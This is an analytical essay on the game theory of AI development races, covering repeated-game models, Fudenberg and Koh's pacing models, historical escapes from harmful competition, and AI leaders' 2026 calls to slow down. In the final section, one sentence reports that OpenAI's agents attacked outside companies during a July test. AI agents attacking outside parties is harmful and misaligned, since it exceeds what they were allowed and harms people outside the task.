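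Forgiving strategies may win out in the long run, at least in theory. *The Evolutionary Robustness of Forgiveness and Cooperation* (Dal Bó and Pujals, 2018) models a population in which strategies spread if they earn more than average. When players are very patient and mistakes are rare, neither always racing nor grim trigger can reliably resist new strategies, because forgiving strategies do better. Win-stay-lose-shift can resist them. Its users hold back if both players made the same choice in the previous round and race if they made different ones, so after a single mistake they both race once and then return to restraint. In experiments, however, people rarely play this way.

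Most people use simple strategies when they can see each other's choices clearly. Always racing, grim trigger and tit-for-tat accounted for most of the play in 15 of the 17 sets of conditions that Dal Bó and Fréchette compare. People become more patient when choices can go wrong. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber ran an experiment in which a computer reversed each choice with a probability of one in eight and showed both players only the resulting moves. Some players waited for a second or third apparent race before they responded, or held back again after a period of punishment. These strategies accounted for 74% of play, compared with 47% when the computer carried out every choice correctly.

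Researchers disagree about which strategies people use. In *It's Payback Time*, Bigoni, Casari and colleagues reanalysed the data from the experiment with reversed choices and found that most of the behavior that looked like tit-for-tat is explained by Payback, a similar strategy that can be an equilibrium. In *Cooperation, but no reciprocity*, Breitmoser (2013) argues that people choose at random after a round in which only one player raced. Dal Bó and Fréchette, responding to a later paper of Breitmoser's, point out that once players had some experience, five fixed strategies exactly match 84% of play in games that lasted more than one round.

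In one experiment the survey covers, players' average payoffs fell as their information about each other's choices became less accurate, but in two others they did not. These experiments had a fixed error rate, whereas a government that sees signs of a secret AI project doesn't know how often such signs are wrong.

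## When the race can end before anyone responds

Repeated play makes restraint possible because a rival can respond to racing in a later round. But if someone builds AI powerful enough to settle the race, there may be no later round. Whether the threat of a response still deters racing depends on how likely the race is to end before a rival can respond.

### When AGI can arrive in any round

Abraham and colleagues extended RAND's two-country model to cover this case. In each round the countries hold back or race, and AGI then arrives with a fixed probability. If it arrives, they receive the payoffs of the single-choice game and play ends. Otherwise they play another round, so the continuation probability δ is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round.

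The earlier example with a shared cost of 1 (and A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3) was a prisoner's dilemma, in which a country gets 6.6 if it races alone, 6 if both hold back and 5 if both race. It remains one over any number of rounds if each country has to fix its pace at the start. But suppose both play grim trigger, so that one act of racing leads both to race from then on. A country that races first gets 6.6 if AGI arrives in that round, and 5 if it arrives later. It expects

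6.6(1−δ) + 5δ,

which is less than 6 when δ exceeds 0.375. The threat therefore works unless AGI has at least a 62.5% chance of arriving before the rival can respond.

The required confidence falls too. For a choice between grim trigger and always racing, it is

p* = (1−δ)(0.5−x)(A−B)/c,

which is the single-choice formula multiplied by the chance that AGI arrives in the first round. A country that wrongly trusts its rival is at a disadvantage only if AGI arrives before it can respond. In the example, p* is 80% when δ is 0.5 and 32% when δ is 0.8.

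A more decisive prize makes the condition stricter. If coming second is a calamity worth −10, δ must exceed 0.75.

### Profits along the way

These figures assume that the countries earn the same from their existing AI whatever their pace. Abraham and colleagues also let pace affect interim returns, the benefits of incremental progress in each round before AGI arrives. The table applies their condition for grim trigger to the same example, with the original B of 2.

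| Interim returns per round, compared with a joint race | δ at which grim trigger sustains restraint |
|---|---|
| No difference | Above 0.375 |
| Racing alone earns 0.5 more | Above 0.55 |
| Racing alone earns 1 more | Never |
| Racing alone earns 1 more, and joint restraint earns 0.1 more | Above 0.67 |
| Joint restraint earns 0.1 less | Between 0.42 and 0.89 |

A country that races alone may win customers from its rival for a round, which adds to the temptation to race. A small advantage from joint restraint can outweigh this gain if the countries expect many more rounds. Joint restraint might offer such an advantage by saving both countries the expense of competing for the same customers.

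If faster progress instead brings both countries more income, a high δ can make restraint less attractive, because the sacrifice of 0.1 per round adds up over enough rounds to outweigh the danger. When δ is above about 0.91, both countries prefer the joint race, and the game is deadlock. Two countries that expect AGI to be far away may therefore have less reason to hold back than two that expect it fairly soon.

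### Racing past the safety threshold

In RAND's model, the effects of racing don't carry over from one round to the next. A country that has raced for ten rounds has no lead in the eleventh, and the danger disappears if both countries hold back in the round when AGI arrives. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets capability and danger build up over time.

At every moment, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 for a pause to 1 for racing. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits can happen at any time, but only while the more capable firm is above the threshold.

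The rate at which disaster arrives is called the hazard. A hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster within one unit of time. The hazard may be constant above the threshold or rise as the more capable firm moves further past it. A pause doesn't remove the danger immediately, because the AI the firms have already built stays dangerous until safety catches up.

A firm's profit rises at the rate α with its own capability and falls at the rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They can either race or pace, where pacing means advancing along the safety threshold at speed g.

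The outcome depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a joint race from the threshold worth as much to each firm as the actual hazard does. Fudenberg and Koh compare it with two cutoffs:

- The lower cutoff is (1−g)(α−β). Racing is faster than pacing by 1−g, so this is the extra profit growth that the firms get by racing together. Below it, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
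- The upper cutoff is (1−g)α. This is the extra profit growth that a firm gets from racing when its rival's progress is fixed. Between the cutoffs, pacing and racing are both equilibria. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium and a policy of always racing is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh's example also uses a discount rate of 3, so profits that start at 1 and grow at a steady rate are worth 1/(3 − growth + hazard). If both firms pace, profits grow at 0.5 with no hazard, so each firm's profits are worth 0.4. If both race, profits grow at 1. If only one races, its profits grow at 1.5, because its own progress adds 2 and its rival's subtracts 0.5.

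| Constant hazard | Race while the rival keeps pacing | Both pace | Both race | What survives as an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.556 | 0.400 | 0.435 | Racing |
| 0.9 | 0.417 | 0.400 | 0.345 | Pacing and racing |
| 1.2 | 0.370 | 0.400 | 0.313 | Pacing |

In the first row, the firms themselves do better when both race than when both pace. The game is therefore deadlock, so a treaty between the two firms would not help them, however well they enforced it.

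The middle row would be a prisoner's dilemma if the rival kept pacing whatever happened, because racing alone is worth 0.417 and joint pacing 0.4. But these firms see each other's progress immediately, so a firm that starts to race can expect its rival to do the same at once. It then gets 0.345 from a joint race, which is less than it would get from joint pacing, so the game is an assurance game.

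At a hazard of 1.2, a firm in the lead gains by pacing for a while even if its rival never stops racing, so the leader is close to being in a harmony game. The follower still races until it catches up, because while it is behind, racing can raise its profit without adding to the danger.

### Slowing down before the rival does

In the middle region, the leader's decision depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, in which a leader on the safety threshold is 0.1 ahead. If it paces until the follower catches up and the follower then keeps racing, the leader has to resume racing too. Slowing down is then worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing all along, because the short period of safety doesn't make up for the lost lead.

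If the follower instead starts to pace once it has caught up, their formulas give slowing down a value of about 0.370. The leader therefore gains by slowing down if it thinks its rival is more than about 17% likely to pace. This threshold is low because the leader would see at once if the rival were still racing, so it would lose little by being wrong.

A leader loses more by giving up a longer lead. Once the lead exceeds about 0.29, where the leader earns roughly 2.4 times as much as its rival, the leader does better by racing than by slowing down immediately, even if the rival is certain to pace after catching up.

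Pacing may also stop being worthwhile if firms start too late. Suppose two level firms have raced past the threshold, beyond which the hazard is a constant 0.9. To return to safety they have to pause, giving up growth while the danger continues. If they are more than about 0.06 above the threshold, both prefer to keep racing. They would reach that point after racing together for only about 0.12 units of time. An assurance game can therefore become a deadlock game while the firms wait for each other, even if their beliefs about the danger don't change.

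### Racing in secret

Fudenberg and Koh then drop the assumption that firms see each other's progress immediately. A firm now develops a model internally and deploys it after a fixed time L, the observation lag, and its rival first learns of the model at deployment. A firm that races in secret gets ahead by (1−g)L before its rival responds. Both then race at the same speed, so the firm keeps that lead until disaster strikes.

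Between the two cutoffs, if the hazard never rises above the upper one, there is a longest lag, L*, at which pacing is still an equilibrium. At that lag, a secret race followed by an open one is worth the same as pacing. Below the lower cutoff, no lag is short enough to make pacing an equilibrium. At or above the upper cutoff, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, because a firm would gain nothing by racing even if its rival never caught it.

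With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, L* is about 0.61. For level firms, the table compares always racing with pacing until the firm sees its rival racing.

| Observation lag | Race first (T) | Both pace (R) | Both race (P) | Pace until the rival's racing is visible (S) | p* | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.353 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.329 | 25% | Assurance game |
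| 0.1 | 0.360 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.316 | 42% | Assurance game |
| 0.3 | 0.382 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.284 | 77% | Assurance game |
| 0.5 | 0.395 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.269 | 94% | Assurance game |
| 0.7 | 0.403 | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.262 | None | Prisoner's dilemma |

A longer lag increases both the gain from racing secretly and the loss from trusting a rival that races. As the lag grows, each firm has to be very sure that the other won't race long before the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is already risk-dominant at lags above about 0.13, less than a quarter of L*. Shortening a lag from 0.5 to 0.1 would reduce the required confidence from 94% to 42%, though the game would be an assurance game at either lag.

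A less dangerous race allows less delay, with L* about 0.09 at a hazard of 0.6, compared with 0.35 at 0.8. A joint race remains an equilibrium however short the lag. If its rival is equally capable and racing, a firm that slows down loses profit without reducing the danger, because the rival's capability then determines the hazard.

The comparison between the lag and how quickly a lead becomes valuable carries over to real AI races, but these times do not translate directly into months. If one unit were a year, a discount rate of 3 would mean that firms valued profit a year away at only about 5% of profit today.

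Actual lags are long enough to matter. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that frontier companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before a possible release. Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, available internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. The full lag is longer because it begins when a company decides to race, before it has trained the model.

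In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an internal AI earns nothing and endangers nobody until the firm deploys it. If a company can use an undeployed AI to speed up its own research, its hidden lead will grow faster than the formula assumes, and the longest tolerable lag will be shorter. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators inside companies could shorten the lag. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

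### Waiting for the other firm to stop

Rivals may be slow to notice when a firm stops racing, as well as when it starts. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh consider two firms that can't restart once they stop, for instance because rebuilding their teams and infrastructure would cost too much. News that one firm has stopped reaches the other after a random delay. If the news is immediate, neither firm goes past a definite limit. If it is slow enough, there can be an equilibrium in which the firms race forever and disaster is certain.

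When news travels fast, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but they may stop after the limit. Each would prefer the other to stop first, because the firm that continues gets a little further ahead before it learns that its rival has stopped. Since a firm gains little by waiting, the average overshoot is at most of the same order as the average delay in the news.

In one of the paper's examples, endless racing can be an equilibrium only if a firm takes more than 15 units of time, on average, to notice that its rival has stopped. The example uses a discount rate of 10% per unit. If a unit is a year, the delay would have to be more than 15 years. The threshold is this long because the example assumes a very high hazard, equivalent to a 63% chance of disaster in each unit of time, which makes stopping so valuable that a firm will do it even if its rival takes years to notice.

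Faster news can also make an agreement harder to keep when a firm suspects that its rival will never stop. If the firms have agreed on a date to stop together, a firm can keep racing past that date until it hears that the other has stopped, and the faster the news, the less it loses by waiting. In the same example, if each firm thinks there is an 8% chance that its rival is willing to stop, they can still stop together when the average delay is above about 2.3 units. Between 0.56 and 2.3, each would rather wait for confirmation, and every equilibrium is an endless race. Below 0.56, a willing rival would respond so quickly that a firm does better by stopping first.

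This is a narrow exception to the argument for faster monitoring. With these numbers, it applies only when the chance that the rival is willing to stop is between about 7% and 12%.

### More firms, neglected safety and harm to others

Most of Fudenberg and Koh's results are for two firms, but they extend the limit under immediate news to any number. When only one firm is still racing, it prefers to stop, so either of the last two can stop, knowing that the other will follow. The same reasoning applies to larger groups. With delayed news, a group has to allow for its least transparent member. Trust is also harder to establish in a larger group. If the leader in the earlier example faced five such followers, with the same payoffs and independent decisions, it would need to be about 70% sure of each to be 17% sure of them all.

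In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, safety progresses at the same speed whether or not the firms race. If safety has to compete with speed for resources, as it does in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a race could slow down the safety research on which pacing depends. If slower research lowered g from 0.5 to 0.3, the cutoffs would rise to 0.7 and 1.4, and racing would become an equilibrium at a constant hazard of 1.2, where it was not one before. The tradeoff between safety and speed can also help, because in the University of Chicago's account of that model, a firm that convincingly commits to more safety and a slower pace gives its competitors reason to slow down too.

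Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model care about disaster only because it ends their profits. At a hazard of 0.3 they prefer to race, although disaster has a 26% chance of occurring within one unit of time and is certain eventually. Everyone else would share that risk but not the profits, so a race that is deadlock for the firms can still be very bad for the world. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms counted any of this wider harm. In the example, the deadlock would end if a disaster also made each firm lose a fixed amount roughly equal to the value of its business under pacing. AI company leaders who expect a disaster to kill them may already count a loss of that size.

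### A finish line

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, no firm ever wins outright, and a follower can always respond by racing, even if it never catches up. This assumption is reasonable if Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a small lead is not decisive. If the first AGI would settle the race, RAND's model fits better. The time rivals take to notice racing and respond then determines the length of a round.

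Suppose AGI has an even chance of arriving each year, if it has not already arrived. If rivals need six weeks to respond, δ is about 0.92, and p* in the RAND example is only 12%. If they need a year, p* is 80%, and if they need more than about 17 months, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If AGI instead has an even chance of arriving each month, a six-week lag requires 99% confidence. The relevant odds are those that apply once a country is racing. These may be worse because racing could bring AGI sooner, whereas Abraham and colleagues assume that it affects who gets AGI first but not when it arrives.

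Both countries may also know in advance that from a certain date the chance of AGI arriving within a round will stay above 62.5%. If so, both will race from that date. That removes the reason for restraint in the round before, and so on back to the present, as in a game with a known last round.

Uncertainty about the date can prevent this. Suppose δ is 0.8 now, and each round has a 10% chance that the next one begins the final stretch. Holding back until then is worth about 5.7 to each country, and racing now is worth about 5.3.

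## Which game past escapes from harmful competition were

People have escaped harmful competition before. Chinese families stopped binding their daughters' feet, ice-hockey players started wearing helmets, governments phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals. A hopeful explanation is that the rivals were already in an assurance game and only needed confidence that the others would cooperate. If that is the usual pattern, AI developers may need little more than that.

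An agreement that works is weak evidence that the rivals were in an assurance game. If they race for years, sign an agreement and then hold back, they may have preferred joint restraint to racing alone all along. But the same events could follow if the agreement included a penalty that made racing alone less attractive, or if new technology made racing pointless in the same years. Studying only competitions that ended also makes assurance games seem more common than they are, because assurance games are easier to end than prisoner's dilemmas. Better evidence would show what a rival would have done if it had been sure the others would hold back and had faced no punishment for racing.

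### Foot-binding

Chinese families bound girls' feet for about a thousand years. When a daughter was about six to eight, they bent her four smaller toes under the foot and wrapped it in a tight bandage day and night, which left her crippled and largely housebound. Perhaps one girl in ten died. *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation* (Mackie 1996) argues that the practice persisted because of the marriage market. Binding is the equivalent of racing here, and leaving the feet natural is the equivalent of holding back. A family that held back alone might find no good husband for its daughter, so P exceeded S even for families that thought the practice useless.

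In 1874 missionaries founded a society whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. Larger societies promoted the pledge in the 1890s and told people that the rest of the world did not bind women's feet. One eventually had 300,000 members. The practice then collapsed. In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area 125 miles south of Peking, the rate of binding fell from 99% in 1889 to 94% in 1899 and to zero in 1919.

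Mackie explains the collapse with a diagram devised by the economist Thomas Schelling. As an invented example, let x be the share of other families that leave their daughters' feet natural, and suppose that binding is worth 2x to a family and natural feet are worth 6x − 2.

| Other families with natural feet | Value of binding | Value of natural feet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −2 |
| One third | 0.67 | 0 |
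| Half | 1 | 1 |
| All | 2 | 4 |

Foot-binding is an assurance game with many players. If a third of the families stop together, they are as well off as when everyone bound, and a larger group that stops together is better off. But the remaining families will follow on their own only after half have stopped.

The temptation to break the pledge lasts until the group reaches the larger of these thresholds, as Schelling (1973) had already shown in *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*. Mackie wrongly writes that it disappears at the smaller one. While between a third and a half of families have pledged, each member would do even better by binding its daughter's feet while the others kept their word. Early pledges therefore needed some enforcement. They had it because members pledged in public, at first within church congregations, and a family that broke its word damaged its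 honour.

Persuasion lowers both thresholds. If a campaign makes natural feet worth 1 more at every value of x, the thresholds fall to a sixth and a quarter. A group that makes up a third was too small to change the whole market before the campaign but is now more than large enough.

All of this assumes that R exceeds T, and Mackie's evidence for that is indirect. Some of it concerns infibulation, a severe form of female genital cutting that Mackie thinks persists for the same reason. In a 1980 survey of 70 female and 40 male university students in Somalia, 60% of the women and 58% of the men wanted to abolish genital cutting, but 66% of the women and 50% of the men planned it for their own daughters. At least 26% of the women held both views. Mackie calls this "a sure sign of being trapped in an inferior convention". But people in a prisoner's dilemma would give the same answers, because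 they would want to abolish the practice for everyone but would continue it until then.

The pledge also penalized foot-binding, in addition to reassuring people. Members promised that their sons would not marry women with bound feet, which left those women with fewer potential husbands. With enough members, this penalty for racing could have ended foot-binding even if the game was a prisoner's dilemma.

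Mackie's account of how footbinding spread suggests that greed once mattered. Families copied the ranks above them so that their daughters could marry upwards, and a family that bound before its equals did gained an advantage. Mackie compares this to a theatre where the tallest people, in the front row, stand up and everyone behind has to stand too. The tall people later leave, but the rest of the audience stays standing because anyone who sat down alone would see nothing. On this view, footbinding began as a different game and had become an assurance game long before the reformers arrived. But the missionary Justus Doolittle reported in 1865 that many poor families were still binding their daughters' feet in the hope of a better living, so the older motive may have survived.

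The best evidence that R exceeded T comes from after footbinding collapsed. In 1919 a family in Tinghsien that bound its daughter's feet would have been the only one doing so. If small feet still gave a girl an advantage over her rivals, some family would have had reason to bind, but none did. The new government had banned binding in 1912, but that probably doesn't fully explain the change, because a ban in 1665 had failed entirely despite intimidating penalties. Another explanation, which is harder to rule out, is that the campaign against binding had changed what people admired in a bride.

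The anthropologist Hill Gates proposed another explanation, which Mackie reports in a note. The people Gates surveyed almost never recalled hearing propaganda against binding. Gates argued that binding declined as cheap factory goods displaced the textiles that women with bound feet had made at home. If so, binding had become less worthwhile whatever the neighbours did, and the pledges did little to end it outside the cities and the elite. Mackie replied that the societies could have influenced villagers indirectly, and that Gates also found binding ended quickly wherever it ended.

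The pledge has since worked in Senegal too. In 1998 Mackie learned that villages there had invented a similar one against genital cutting without knowing of the 1996 article. This supports the method but doesn't show which game the villagers were in. Foot-binding was probably an assurance game by the time it ended, but it is much less certain that it was one before the campaign began.

### Hockey helmets

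In 1969 Teddy Green, a hockey player with the Boston Bruins, suffered a brain injury when he was hit with a stick. Schelling quotes a *Newsweek* article from that year on why players still went without helmets. Many believed a helmet would make them less effective and put them at a disadvantage. Others feared ridicule, and the star Bobby Hull cited vanity. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet but he didn't, "because the other guys don't", and everyone would wear one if the league required it. After seeing Green, Don Awrey declared that he would wear a helmet whatever anyone said, but Schelling noted that Awrey was still playing without one.

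These motives can produce different games. Suppose a helmet is worth 3 in safety. A bareheaded player gains an edge over a player in a helmet, who loses the same amount. A player who wears a helmet when the others don't may also be ridiculed.

| Edge | Ridicule | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | −1 | Assurance game |
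| 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | Harmony |

Suppose a player was sure that everyone else would wear a helmet. He would take his own off if he valued the edge from playing without one more than his safety, but he would keep it on if fear of ridicule was what had stopped him from wearing it. The player who went bareheaded because the others did seems to have been in an assurance game. The players who worried about being at a disadvantage could have been in any of the three games, depending on how large they thought the disadvantage was.

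According to the Taipei Times (2005), hockey players left to themselves invariably skated without helmets, yet almost always favoured a compulsory rule in secret ballots. These votes rule out deadlock, because they show that players preferred everyone wearing helmets to no one wearing them. But like the Somali students' answers, they fit a prisoner's dilemma as well as an assurance game. It would have been more useful to ask each player whether he would wear a helmet if all the others did and there was no rule.

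A rule can work in either game, though for different reasons. Schelling pointed out that a rule can change payoffs just by existing. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player is timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. If a rule removes the ridicule, the assurance game in the table becomes harmony, and players will wear helmets even if nobody enforces the rule. In the prisoner's dilemma, the league also has to punish players who take their helmets off.

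The National Hockey League later came close to running the missing test. In 1979 it made helmets compulsory for new players but let existing players choose. Most players already wore them. Craig MacTavish, the last player without a helmet, played until 1997, by which time he could be certain that every opponent wore one. For him T apparently exceeded R, although habit may have mattered more than any competitive advantage. The players who started wearing helmets before the rule, or did so later despite being exempt, evidently didn't need a penalty. So the league probably contained players with different payoffs, and a compulsory rule had the advantage of working for all of them.

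### The Montreal Protocol

In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to cut their production and use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), ozone-destroying chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. A country that cuts its use pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, which suggests a prisoner's dilemma. Members also agreed not to trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, and to restrict imports of products containing them. The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that these trade restrictions turned the situation into a coordination problem.

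Suppose there are ten equal countries. Cutting costs a country 3 and brings a benefit of 1 to each of the ten, including itself. Each country then loses 2 by cutting, whatever the others do, although each would gain 7 if all of them cut. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that trade stops between members and outsiders, and that each broken link costs both countries 0.5. If m of the other nine countries have joined, joining is better than staying out by m − 6.5, so a country does better to join only if at least seven of the others have.

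With the trade restrictions, the only country outside the treaty gets 4.5 but would get 7 by joining, so T is now below R. But a country that joins alone now loses 6.5 instead of 2, because it restricts trade with every other country. The treaty's drafters dealt with this problem by having the treaty take effect only after at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. With a similar clause requiring eight members, a country in the example could ratify early at no risk, because it would have no obligations until there were eight and would be better off inside once there were.

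Barrett therefore describes a game being changed, and the Montreal Protocol is poor evidence that countries were in an assurance game to begin with. Which game they started in depends on what they would have done without the threat of losing trade as a punishment. They did not all necessarily start in a prisoner's dilemma either. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would be worth far more to the United States than they cost, mainly by preventing skin cancers, even if no other country made them. On that estimate, the United States was in a harmony game. China and India were in a very different position, and joined only after the members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries with the costs.

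Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the Montreal Protocol. The big consumers all joined, so governments never had to find out whether they would cut off trade with a large country that refused. Cheaper substitutes for CFCs and payments to poorer countries also made restraint more attractive, so it is hard to say how much the trade restrictions contributed to the treaty's success.

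### The nuclear arms race

Strategists commonly treated the nuclear arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In a footnote to the article on helmets, Schelling wondered whether countries with nuclear weapons were instead like a person who wants to carry a weapon if everybody else does but prefers to go unarmed if they don't.

Plous (1985), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, tried to find out what the two sides wanted. The evidence came from a survey of the US Senate, from "surrogate" Soviet political elites, who stood in for Soviet leaders, and from public declarations by both governments. Plous concluded that the arms race was best described as a perceptual dilemma. Each side most preferred mutual disarmament but believed that the other most preferred to arm alone. The payoffs of the two basic games illustrate the idea:

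| One side's payoffs | Both disarm | It arms alone | Both arm | It disarms alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As they really are | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| As its rival imagines them | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Each side has the payoffs of an assurance game but thinks its rival has those of a prisoner's dilemma and will arm regardless. So it arms too, which seems to confirm its rival's fear. With these payoffs, a side has to be 50% sure that its rival will disarm before it disarms itself, so it will keep arming if it thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival wants to arm alone. If something lowers that chance to 30%, it may be able to disarm, although neither side's real payoffs have changed.

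The main problem with the evidence is that leaders tend to describe their own motives kindly. Suppose both superpowers had been in a prisoner's dilemma, and each would have exploited the other's disarmament. Their politicians would still have had good reason to say that they wanted mutual disarmament and that only the enemy wanted superiority, and many would have believed it. A survey would then show the same mismatch between how each side described itself and how its rival described it. The mismatch shows that somebody was wrong, but the error could be in the self-descriptions. The Soviet evidence is weaker still, because surrogates can only guess at what Soviet leaders wanted, and governments write public declarations partly to impress rivals.

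How a government responds to its rival's restraint is a better guide. In August 1985 the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and invited the United States to do the same. Its pause lasted about a year and a half, while the United States went on testing. This suggests that T exceeded R for the United States, though American officials said that the Soviet Union had just completed a series of tests and that they could not reliably verify a ban, so they may have doubted that the restraint was real or would last. A country could also want to keep testing while preferring that both sides had fewer weapons.

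It matters which game is being played because the same gesture can have different effects in each. In a second article, Plous (1987) describes an experiment that compared two strategies. One matched the other player's choices, and the other began with unconditional cooperation and then switched to matching. As one would expect, beginning with cooperation increased the other player's cooperation more in a perceptual dilemma than in a prisoner's dilemma. The political scientist Andrew Kydd calls such efforts to show peaceful motives "reassurance". The result shows how governments might behave in each game, but it can't show which game the superpowers were in, because the experimenter set the payoffs.

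### Whether AI competition has the same features

The four cases only weakly support the idea that rivals usually escape because they were in an assurance game from the start. Foot-binding comes closest to fitting this idea. The Montreal Protocol is the best example of governments changing the game, and the helmet rule probably changed the game for some players and only helped others coordinate. The arms race may have been an assurance game that both sides misperceived, but the surveys don't rule out a prisoner's dilemma.

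In three of the cases, those who held back controlled something that those who raced needed. Families that had taken the pledge decided whom their sons married, the hockey league decided who could play, and the members of the Montreal Protocol controlled most of the market. An AI developer may depend on others for chips, computing power or customers, and to that extent its rivals or their governments have similar leverage. A country that can supply its own chips and customers has less to fear from exclusion.

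Racing was also easy to see in some of these cases. For example, spectators could see who was wearing a helmet. Mackie argued that pledges might matter even more against genital cutting than against foot-binding, because people can't see whether their neighbours have stopped cutting. AI racing is also harder to see, since developers can use new models internally for some time before releasing them. An AI pledge would help less than a village's pledge if a developer could secretly break it and gain a lasting lead.

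These cases also differ from an AI race in how much harm a single mistake can do. Jervis found that cooperation is more likely when a player gains little by exploiting its rival and loses little by being exploited. A hockey player who wore a helmet when his rivals did not might have been at a disadvantage for a few games, and a country that joined the Montreal Protocol too early could have withdrawn. A family that left its daughter's feet unbound risked her chance of marrying, a serious loss, but could still choose differently for the next daughter. If the first advanced AI settles the race, a developer that wrongly trusts its rival may be unable to correct the mistake.

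People in the earlier cases could also see more clearly what they would gain. Players saw Green's injury, and reformers in China could point to the rest of the world, where women didn't bind their feet and families still found husbands for their daughters. AI developers disagree about how likely a disaster is, and no country has tried a long pause that others could learn from.

The most important difference may be that a minority of families could benefit from the pledge against foot-binding. In the example, a group of more than a third of families gained even if all the others went on binding. Schelling's examples show the general point: a few shipowners can pay for a lighthouse and benefit from it however many others use it free, but whaling crews that restrain themselves gain nothing, however many of them there are, if enough others hunt without limit. A pause in AI development is more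 like the limit on whaling, because the developers that stop are still exposed to whatever the others build.

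## What AI companies say and do about slowing down

During 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies called for slower AI development while their companies sped it up. The calls may still be sincere, since a developer in either game may want everyone to slow down. To tell which game a company is in, an analyst needs evidence of what the company would do if it were sure that its rivals were holding back and that nobody could punish it for racing.

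### What the companies asked for

Anthropic warned on June 4 that AI might soon design and build its own successors with little human input. It wanted the world "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*. Anthropic's condition, Fortune (2026) reports, was that several well-resourced labs in several countries agree to stop on the same terms. Anthropic wrote that a lab pausing alone "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less (quoted in Dawn's *Anthropic urges AI labs to pause development, warns humans risk losing control*).

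So Anthropic preferred joint restraint to a joint race (R over P) and saw little point in stopping alone. Both views are compatible with either game, because they don't show whether Anthropic would stop if the others stopped first. That depends on whether it prefers joint restraint (R) to racing while the others hold back (T).

On July 28, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and smaller labs published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatories that day, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026), and 1,324 according to an August 2 blog post by the programmer Simon Willison. Amodei and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, were among them. The signatories wanted the US government to back international work on ways "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in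 AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described these as tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary.

The letter is consistent with both games. An option to slow down barely constrains a company until somebody uses it, and a player in a prisoner's dilemma has as much reason to want that option as a player in an assurance game. Most of the signatories also don't set their company's pace. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but in its statement, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, it expected the need for pacing to come "at some point in the future". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma in its headline, but companies that are reluctant to slow down first could be in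 either game.

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies had to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked outside companies during a test in July. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Altman and Musk responded favourably (Karpf, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, 2026), as did Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

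Amodei argued that coordinated pacing would allow time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a reason to prefer joint restraint to a joint race, but it also applies in a prisoner's dilemma, where a company gains an advantage by continuing after the others slow down. Amodei also warned that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. A company that would gladly keep an unenforced agreement might therefore still need the government's help to make one.

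In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejected a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons, which bear on different payoffs. The first is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. This is a fear of holding back alone, and it would no longer apply if those states stopped too. The second is that AI has great benefits, which a pause would postpone even if everyone joined it. This lowers R. The third is that companies can build AI safely, which implies a low q. The last two reasons would still apply if every rival stopped, so Amodei could be in a prisoner's dilemma, or even deadlock, over a complete pause and in an assurance game over a slower pace.

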